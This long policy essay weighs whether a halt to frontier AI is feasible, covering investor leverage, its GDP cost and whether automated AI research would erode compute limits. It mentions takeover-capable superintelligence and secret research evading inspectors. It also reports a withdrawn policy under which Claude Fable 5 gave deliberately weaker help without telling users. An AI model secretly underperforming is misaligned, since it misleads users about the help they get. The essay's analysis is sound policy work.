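Anthropic's founders and trustees, rather than its investors, hold the power to slow or stop it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks like a sound governing body but not a safety body. Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does.

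### Suppliers that finance their own customers

Some of Anthropic's largest investors are also its suppliers. When Nvidia or Broadcom buys Anthropic's shares, Anthropic can spend the cash on that company's chips, returning the money as sales. These investors have more to lose from a halt than ordinary shareholders, because they would lose a customer as well as the value of their shares.

Cloud providers have even closer ties to AI companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own shares in it, and sell its models to their customers. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, who complain that the company doesn't disclose how much it pays each provider. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud alone.

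A supplier could cut off an AI company's resources faster than any shareholder could. SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic, rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. At the full rate, that is more than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. If SpaceX ended the contract, Anthropic would have three months to replace those chips in a market where it already pays extra for short-term supply.

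Someone could use that kind of power to slow frontier AI development. But SpaceX has no obvious reason to give up $15 billion a year, and the company that took over the chips might well train its own frontier model on them. Anthropic is also reducing its exposure. It has signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom and plans to replace short-term rentals with dedicated data centers.

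Investors can keep some control by paying in stages. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary published before the real prospectus, says that Amazon's investment could reach $33 billion, with part of it tied to milestones. An investor could in principle make passing safety tests one of the milestones, and withhold money if the company failed them.

### Have investors ever slowed a lab for safety reasons?

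It is hard to find a case of investors using their power to slow or halt an AI company. In the best-known clash over control of an AI lab, investors had great influence and used it to keep the company running as before. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. The board never said that it acted over safety, so the episode doesn't clearly show how investors would respond to a halt made for safety reasons.

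Some investors may have turned down AI companies because they feared the technology, but nobody would have noticed because other investors took their place. One fund that refuses to buy shares raises a company's cost of capital very slightly. To stop the company, nearly all of its potential funders would have to refuse together, and each would give up a chance of large profits that the others could then take. Anthropic's IPO made a joint refusal even harder by letting anyone with a brokerage account buy shares.

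The belief that investors acted as a check on AI companies therefore rests on their power to refuse funding, which none of them had used for safety reasons. Investors lost that power over Anthropic when it passed the second threshold, though a bad year could restore it. A government's ability to order a halt to training never depended on whether the companies make money.

Some developers never depended on outside investors. Google and Meta pay for their models mainly out of advertising revenue, and founders hold a majority of the votes at both. In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba has revenue from online shopping and cloud computing. If investors refused to fund AI labs, OpenAI would have to shrink first, and many of its customers would probably move to Google.

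## Has AI spending become too important to the US economy to stop?

Even if investors cannot stop AI companies, the losses they would suffer might deter a government from doing so. The argument is that a halt would crash the stock market and cause a recession, so no government would order one. AllMind's *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* quotes that former czar, David Sacks, as saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the US economy".

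Harpaz wants a moratorium on AI hardware before a halt becomes politically impossible, and says the cost of stopping has grown quickly. Harpaz says that stopping in 2023 would have cost tens of billions of dollars of venture capital, and that by early 2026 it would have caused losses in index funds and pensions across the country.

A halt would cost the US economy much less than the size of the AI boom suggests, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. A fall in the stock market is the bigger danger. Under the assumptions below, a halt would cost between 0.2% and 3% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and probably only a loss near the top of that range would cause a recession.

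### How much the industry spends

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion in capital expenditures in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), gives a figure of roughly $300 billion for 2025, but its list of AI firms leaves out Microsoft.

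Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, uses a broader measure that covers data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them. This spending is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Some of it would have happened without the AI boom, and Furman estimates that spending in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP.

The boom may be far from its peak. A paper by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That would be larger relative to the economy than the railroad, highway or telecom booms, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026).

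Companies increasingly borrow the money they spend on AI. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns of debt structures that "mask real risk", and Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026) says much of the $3.1 trillion already put into American AI came from debt whose repayment depends on unproven revenues. Debt makes a halt more dangerous because a borrower that defaults can cause its lender to fail too.

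### Why imports matter

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up spending and subtracting imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data center, including $60 on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $60, so GDP rises by $40, the part produced in the United States. If the company cancels the project, the United States loses that $40 of production and foreign suppliers lose $60 of sales.

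Furman assumes the real import share is higher, at 75%. The share is close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction. Multiplying the extra spending (1.3% of GDP) by the 25% that stays in the country gives about 0.3% of GDP. Furman reached the same figure with the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which also accounts for interest rates and knock-on effects.

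Trade data support the idea that imports cancel out much of the AI boom's contribution to GDP growth. *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses' import growth in 2025* (Monroe, 2026) found that AI-related goods accounted for most of the recent growth in imported inputs. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison leaves out data center construction, which is mostly domestic.

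Adjusting for imports removes most of the difference between Harpaz's claim that AI investment supplied 20% to 40% of US growth in 2025 and Furman's 0.3%. If the economy grew 2% that year, 20% to 40% of growth would be 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. If 75% of the investment was spent on imports, the net contribution was 0.1 to 0.2 points, or 5% to 10% of growth. AllMind reports that AI-related spending supplied 1.52 of 2.0 points of growth in the first quarter of 2026. The same adjustment reduces that to about 0.4 points.

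The two estimates also measure different things. Harpaz's figure is a share of one year's growth, whereas Furman compares the whole economy after two years of the boom with what it would have been otherwise. Without the boom, some of the workers, electricity and loans that went into data centers would have gone elsewhere, as Yglesias (2026) also notes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*.

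AI spending seems to have displaced other investment. Private investment outside data centers and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction fell 22% over the past year. These figures could also mean that the rest of the economy is weak and depends on AI spending, though Furman notes that the economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above target. In such an economy, extra demand from AI pushes up interest rates and makes it harder for other builders to borrow.

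AI spending has also raised some prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that demand for memory chips and other inputs had raised overall inflation. A halt would ease that pressure and give the Federal Reserve more room to cut interest rates if the economy weakened.

### The stock market is the larger risk

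When people say that AI is keeping the US out of recession, they could mean either the investment itself or the extra spending by people who feel richer as share prices rise, according to Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute. Furman estimates that AI investment and the stock boom each added 0.3% to GDP and together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

Furman attributes about 40% of the growth in the US stock market's total value since ChatGPT's launch in 2022 to seven companies. Harpaz reports that the seven largest technology stocks made up 34% of the S&P 500 index in early 2026, so even someone who has never chosen an AI stock may have a good deal of money in AI companies through a retirement fund. More than half of American families own shares in some form, but the richest tenth own most of the stock and would take most of the losses if prices fell.

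Nvidia's troubles in November 2026 were a small test of what happens when AI stocks fall. Its shares dropped as much as 14% on November 12 after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned (PBS News, *Sharp swings for Nvidia and oil prices weigh on Wall Street*, 2026). By November 25 the company had lost more than $2 trillion of its October value (Bomey, *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades*, 2026). An Atlanta Fed forecast still showed rapid economic growth in the fourth quarter.

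This is mildly reassuring, but two weeks is too short to see how shoppers respond. By a common rule of thumb, households eventually cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. A $2 trillion loss would therefore reduce yearly spending by about $60 billion, or 0.2% of GDP.

The political response is better evidence for the claim that no government would order a halt. *Nvidia Stock Has Now Fallen Far Below When Jensen Huang Was First* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Trump ordered Nvidia to reinstate Huang and the board obeyed. The shares gained almost $1 trillion in value in a day, then fell below their price when he resigned. A president who intervenes to rescue one company's share price would be very reluctant to deliberately cause a much larger fall.

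### What a halt would cut

Under a narrow halt, companies could keep the revenue they earn from existing models and perhaps increase it, since Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. But investors have paid for much more than today's revenue. Wachter and Wachter warn that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in line with their spending. In their model, the investment breaks even only if productivity soon rises by a factor of about 2.7. A halt would make such a rise much less likely, and share prices could fall sharply even if companies kept all their customers.

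Orders for new chips would fall too, because a halt would free many of the chips that companies now use for research and training. Anthropic spent about a quarter of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so after a halt it could serve far more customers with the hardware it already has. Other companies may have less capacity to free up.

Data centers already under construction would be more likely to go ahead than planned ones. Once a data center is nearly finished, its owner will usually complete it if income from inference would cover the remaining cost. This would especially protect American jobs, because most construction spending stays in the country. Based on Furman's import shares, canceling $100 of computers reduces US GDP by about $10, while canceling $100 of construction reduces it by about $90. Harpaz's proposed ban on making and selling new AI chips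 for data centers would do more damage, because new data centers would have few chips to install.

The table gives a rough range of losses. These losses include lost production and spending, but not the benefits people would have gained from better AI.

| Case | Spending that stops | Fall in AI stocks | Loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: companies finish most projects and sell more inference | A third of the spending above trend | A third of the gains from the boom | 0.2%, or about $70 billion a year |
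| Middle: Furman's estimate for the end of the boom | All spending above trend | All the gains from the boom | 0.75% by the second year, or about $250 billion a year |
| Severe: a chip ban that sets off a credit crisis | All $840 billion | $10 trillion | 3%, or about $1 trillion a year |

In the mild case, the loss is a third of Furman's 0.6%, or 0.2%. In the middle case, Furman expects the end of the boom to cut growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point the year after, which he describes as "nothing resembling a recession". An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2% a year would still grow in both cases.

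The severe case assumes that 75% of the canceled spending would have gone to imports, which leaves a direct loss of about 0.6% of GDP. It also assumes that companies with medium or high exposure to AI, which Harpaz valued at $20 trillion, lose half their value. At three cents per dollar, that $10 trillion loss takes another 0.9% off GDP. The table doubles the 1.5% total to 3% to allow for loan defaults and reduced lending. If the whole loss came in one year, an economy that would have grown 2% would shrink by 1%. The doubling is a guess, and it affects the result more than any other assumption in the table.

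Furman's model may understate the danger because it treats a bust as roughly the reverse of a boom, only faster. A crash can bankrupt lenders, while rising share prices do not create many new ones. Furman says the model is not "the definitive truth".

Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) considers restricting the most powerful data centers to slow AI progress fivefold instead of stopping it. It also allows for a 15% slowdown elsewhere, because regulators could not perfectly separate harmless research from the research they wanted to stop. One reply was that money taken out of AI stocks would move to the next-best investment. Share prices can adjust quickly, but data center workers need time to find other jobs.

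Delaying a halt would probably make it more costly. According to Furman, the data center buildout alone has raised GDP by 0.3% so far, and will have raised it by about 0.45% by the end of 2028 if spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP. If spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the figure will be about 0.7%. A halt two years from now could therefore cost more than twice as much in lost investment as a halt now, but still less than 1% of GDP before any losses from a stock market crash.

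A halt could cost the economy much more if AI comes to drive productivity across it. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that AI able to replace human labor would eventually supply nearly all growth, so stopping it would be like halting technology itself. Economists disagree widely about this. Wachter and Wachter cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years, while Amodei expects it to compress decades of scientific progress into years. Carollo and colleagues have found only small productivity effects so far. Businesses could still find new uses for existing models during a halt, so the country would give up only the growth that requires better ones.

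### Have governments accepted larger losses?

Since 2000, the United States has been through at least three shocks larger than the middle case, counting the fall in share prices as well as GDP.

| Shock | Fall in share prices | Fall in GDP | Unemployment | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-com collapse, 2000–02 | 78% (Nasdaq) | Less than 1% | From about 4% to 6.3% | The Federal Reserve cut interest rates from 6.5% to 1%; Congress cut taxes |
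| Financial crisis, 2007–09 | 57% (S&P 500) | About 4% | From 5% to 10% | Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue banks and other firms, then passed a large stimulus |
| Pandemic, 2020 | 34% (S&P 500) | About 9% | From 3.5% to 14.8% | Congress spent about $5 trillion on relief over two years |

The dot-com collapse is the closest precedent for the end of an AI boom. Investors had paid huge sums for internet companies that made little profit, and telecom companies had borrowed to lay far more cable than anyone needed. The government let many of these companies fail, and the recession that followed was mild. But the AI buildout is already larger relative to the economy than the telecom buildout was, so a collapse could do more harm.

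In 2008 the losses fell on banks. Officials let Lehman Brothers fail in September, saw credit dry up, and then rescued much of the rest of the financial system. This is the best historical support for the view that governments will not tolerate a crash. It also suggests that a government could make a halt less costly by protecting lenders while letting AI shareholders lose their money. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, expects AI companies to demand bailouts if the market collapses and urges policymakers to prepare to refuse.

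The pandemic shows that governments can deliberately accept enormous economic losses. In 2020 state governors closed businesses across the country, and GDP fell about three times as much as in the severe case above. The orders caused only part of that loss, because many people would have stayed home anyway. But the danger was visible in hospitals, and most people expected the closures to be short. A halt to AI would address a danger that many voters doubt, and it would have no clear end date.

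Governments can therefore bear losses on this scale, but they usually do so when the alternative looks worse. Whether a halt is worth the cost depends on the size of the danger. The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that even a 1% risk would justify large economic sacrifices (Stanford GSB, 2026). US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person.

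By the same method, a loss of $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 for each American. A halt that cost this much would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the gains in health and income that better AI could bring, and whether voters would accept the cost. But it suggests that a government convinced of even a small risk of extinction would have good reason to pay.

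The economic cost of a halt can also fall. If the AI boom collapses on its own, investors will already have taken many of the losses that a halt would cause, and fewer people will have AI investments or jobs to protect. Economic dependence on AI spending is therefore a poor candidate for a point of no return. Growing dependence makes a halt more costly, but nobody has identified a level of spending beyond which a halt becomes impossible, and a recession could reverse the trend.

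### Would progress ever restart?

Some people have the opposite worry, that the boom is so fragile that even a temporary pause would end AI progress for a very long time. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that only growing investment and steadily improving chips drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum and market confidence, and the Nvidia scandal showed how easily that confidence can be shaken. Restarting will be hard once momentum is lost, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up. Wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

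Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. Grace compares worrying about such a stop to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames, in case you never get warm again. Grace thinks people with this worry are assuming that people today are much more capable of acting than people in the future will be.

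Wolajacy may well be right about the financial markets. Investors who had lost trillions of dollars to one halt would fear another and might demand much higher returns before paying for new data centers, which could delay a recovery for years. That view is also compatible with the claim that a halt is politically difficult, because officials have most to fear from disturbing a boom that is large and fragile.

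Resuming progress after a halt would not depend entirely on investors. After a short pause, the chips, the models and most of the skilled people would still be there, and companies could pay for new training with revenue from existing models. Better algorithms are also a source of progress, although how quickly they improve depends partly on having compute for experiments. A halt lasting decades would more likely result from governments keeping the ban in force than from investors refusing to return.

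## Would automated AI research defeat a halt?

Better algorithms could restart progress after a halt or undermine one still in force. Until recently, only people found these algorithms. In automated AI research, AI systems design, build and test better AI systems. If that goes far enough, each generation of AI builds a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Automated research would leave governments less time to act and gradually make a limit on training compute less effective. Automation alone would not make a halt impossible, because the automated researchers run on chips that someone can switch off. By late 2026, the leading lab that outsiders had studied most closely was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. However, people there still chose what to work on.

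### Three ways to defeat a halt

The first danger is that AI research could outpace negotiations. If AI compressed several years of progress into one, a company could train a dangerous model before negotiators had finished. The MIRI draft treaty gives states 120 days just to find their large clusters of chips, and some of the tools for supervising those chips would take years to build. Anthropic points out that the inspection systems behind arms treaties took decades. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He wants companies to pause work on frontier algorithms until security and safety research catch up.

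Automation could also reduce the number of people a project needs. Today a frontier lab depends on hundreds or thousands of skilled staff, any of whom can resign or report a violation. Interviews and whistleblower programs, two of the cheapest ways to check for banned research, rely on such people. A company or government that had AI do the research could continue in secret with a small, loyal staff. Inspectors might learn as much from the AI systems' logs as from staff, but they would have to find the project first.

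The third danger is efficiency. Better algorithms already lower the compute that a dangerous model needs, and automated research could lower it much faster.

### When would the loop speed up?

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and uses them to run AIs that do AI research. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to even better software. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

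To double efficiency again, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). But the previous doubling doubled the amount of research the chips can do, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long as the one before. The doublings come faster and faster if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month and that *r* stays constant. For comparison, a doubling takes about seven and a half months if efficiency triples each year.

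| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | About 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | About 2 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | About 6 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | About 2.5 months |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the range that the research nonprofit Forethought uses in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and its median is 1.2. Forethought starts its simulations when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It estimates about a 60% chance that software alone then delivers more than three years of AI progress in under a year. A forum version of the paper equates three years of progress with a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, which counts both chips and software. Forethought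 says its results depend heavily on guesswork.

Better measurements exist only for narrower kinds of software. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil and two colleagues estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, so on that evidence the loop would fade. But chess programs may be a poor guide to frontier AI, for which nobody has a reliable estimate.

The main objection to the model is that researchers also need compute to run experiments. If researchers and compute matter equally, doubling the researchers without adding chips would raise research effort by only 41%, and *r* would have to exceed 2 for the loop to speed up. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last.

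Some discoveries show their value only in large experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 10 to 50 times more efficient at large scale. Other improvements that depend on scale did little or hurt when researchers tried them with less compute. A halt that capped the size of experiments would make such ideas hard to find.

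The objection is strong but not decisive, because more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and better researchers need fewer experiments. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1 even before they are adjusted for experiments, so governments can't use the model to predict whether an explosion will happen. The model does show, however, that limiting experiments is one way to prevent one.

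### How long would a compute limit last?

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods, and a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Once training efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, someone could train that model within the limit. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a 1,000-fold improvement takes log(1,000) / log(*g*) years.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Basis | Years until the limit fails |
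|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training from 2012 to 2023 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | A faster rate that Epoch AI considers possible | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI analysis of 2023–2025, median | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | The same analysis, weighted average | 1.7 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the two fastest rates, 16-fold and 60-fold a year. For each of several capability levels on the Artificial Analysis index, it tracks the smallest amount of compute that had been enough to reach that level so far. The two rates differ only because the author averaged the levels in different ways. The author expected 20-fold progress in the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between twofold and 200-fold. The limit would last ten years at the twofold rate and 16 months at the 200-fold rate.

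Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns that changing the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates of algorithmic progress by nearly a factor of ten. It suggests that better training data may account for most of the gains. If so, a ban on new algorithms would leave much of this progress unrestricted, and governments would have to restrict work on data too.

The 60-fold rate probably overstates how fast a treaty limit would fail. It measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to match an existing model's capability with less compute. They can learn from that model's outputs, and they know the goal is possible. If governments imposed a halt before anyone trained the dangerous model, developers would have no such model to copy, but the faster rates would be more relevant if a company trained it just before the halt.

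A limit of 10^24 FLOP is also not far below the compute used to train existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months.

AI companies openly pursue these gains. In a video for Anthropic's IPO (transcribed in Willison, 2026), co-founder Tom Brown calls them "compute multipliers" and explains that with a fourfold multiplier, a job that took 100 units of compute takes 25. Five fourfold multipliers in a row would yield a 1,024-fold gain. Anthropic expects Claude to eventually find such multipliers by itself.

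Governments could respond by lowering the limit. Each tenfold cut would offset about two years of gains at threefold a year, one year at tenfold, and seven months at 60-fold. But governments could not keep cutting indefinitely. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, a single H100 completes 10^21 FLOP in about 12 days, so enforcing a limit that low would require tracking individual chips.

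The other response is to restrict research as well as training, as the MIRI draft does. All the rates in the table come from years when thousands of people worked on algorithms with fast-growing amounts of compute. Progress would be slower if experiments were illegal and researchers could not publish openly or recruit new people. If a ban cut the annual gain from tenfold to 1.5-fold, the limit would last 17 years instead of three. The 1.5-fold rate is only an illustration, because nobody has tried to suppress research on this scale.

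A halt on training leaves existing models running, and a model that can do AI research could search for better algorithms in a data center that inspectors had approved for ordinary use. Governments would therefore have to control what people use the models for.

Developers have some ability to do this. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with building frontier models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. As Willison recounts, it withdrew the policy after AI researchers protested. The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard suggested the reverse rule, under which the lab with the best model could not use it for frontier research but everyone else could. (Howard does not actually want to slow AI down, and meant the idea as a challenge to labs that say they do.)

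### What the labs report about themselves

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code regardless of quality.

Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. If a researcher spends half the day writing code and AI makes that part eight times faster, the whole job gets done only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the researcher's output would at most double. Kwa, of the testing organization METR, analyzed Anthropic's figure, and one participant in the discussion of that analysis described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

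In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

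Experiments with a fixed goal are more convincing:

- Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.
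- In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception and flattery. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

In all three cases, people chose the problem and a way to score the answer. AI now does this kind of research very well, but it is only part of AI research.

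OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for each workday of human labor. Before June, the agents had put in less time than the people. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", one that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Agent-workdays measure running time, though, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' work.

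### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between mid-August and late October, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic and took no payment. It interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

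METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

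The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable ways to analyze the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The tests mostly had clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it could have helped competitors, so outsiders have to take METR's judgment partly on trust.

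Public scores are a rough check on METR's result, and they fit it. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a rise of 11.5 points in five months, or about twice the earlier pace. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, especially as the first has an error range of about three points either way.

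METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the speed-up will keep compounding, or equivalently that *r* is high enough, which one doubling of the pace can't show.

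### Research judgment

AI is much weaker at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly while working with Claude, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared their answers with the human's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

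*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment more directly. It gives a model two proposals for safety research, and the model has to pick the one that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and another scored below it. Models' research judgment had not improved along with their other abilities, at least on this test.

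Also in November, Epoch AI had six recent models do tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though their scores on Epoch's index are almost equal. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

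Anthropic responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that AI advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well, and rarely through flashes of insight. If people only set the direction, each can steer far more research than before. That supports a large speed-up, but it would be limited as long as people have to choose among a growing number of results. Anthropic has already found that its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

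### Patel's forecast and Erdil's

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position on this question in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

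AI's progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. In 2024 AI models could solve hardly any problems in a high-school mathematics contest. By the autumn of 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask deep questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel answers that AI companies don't need those abilities, because they want to know which training methods work, and that even the transformer mostly combined existing ideas.

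One weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that results in AI research can be harder to check. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but finding out whether a new method improves a frontier model may require an expensive training run. If automated AI researchers have to wait for those runs, they will not progress as quickly as AI mathematicians have.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI working with fixed compute and data can keep improving itself for long. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives such an explosion of self-improvement a 10% to 20% chance within three years and expects full automation of work around 2040. In the same debate, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50%. Kokotajlo also thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, earlier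 than a previous median estimate of late 2028.

The weak scores for research judgment support Erdil's view, while METR's measurements and the speed of progress in mathematics support Patel's. Their disagreement matters less for the timing of a halt than it seems to, because even on Erdil's figures there is a 10% to 20% chance that within three years governments will lose most of their time to respond, and several of the tools they would need take that long to build. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a serious plan and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a treaty.

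### Which threshold would count?

People who treat automated research as a marker could mean one of three events.

The easiest marker to observe is AI writing most of the code. Anthropic passed this point by May 2026, but nothing about a halt changed, because the same people still worked there and training still ran in the same kind of data center.

A measured speed-up matters more. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. The company said in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives this acceleration as one of two reasons to slow down.

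If a twofold speed-up went entirely into efficiency, a threefold annual gain would become ninefold, and the treaty limit in the example above would last about three years instead of six. That would make a halt harder to maintain, but a 1.8-fold speed-up would have almost the same effect, so a factor of two is not a distinct threshold.

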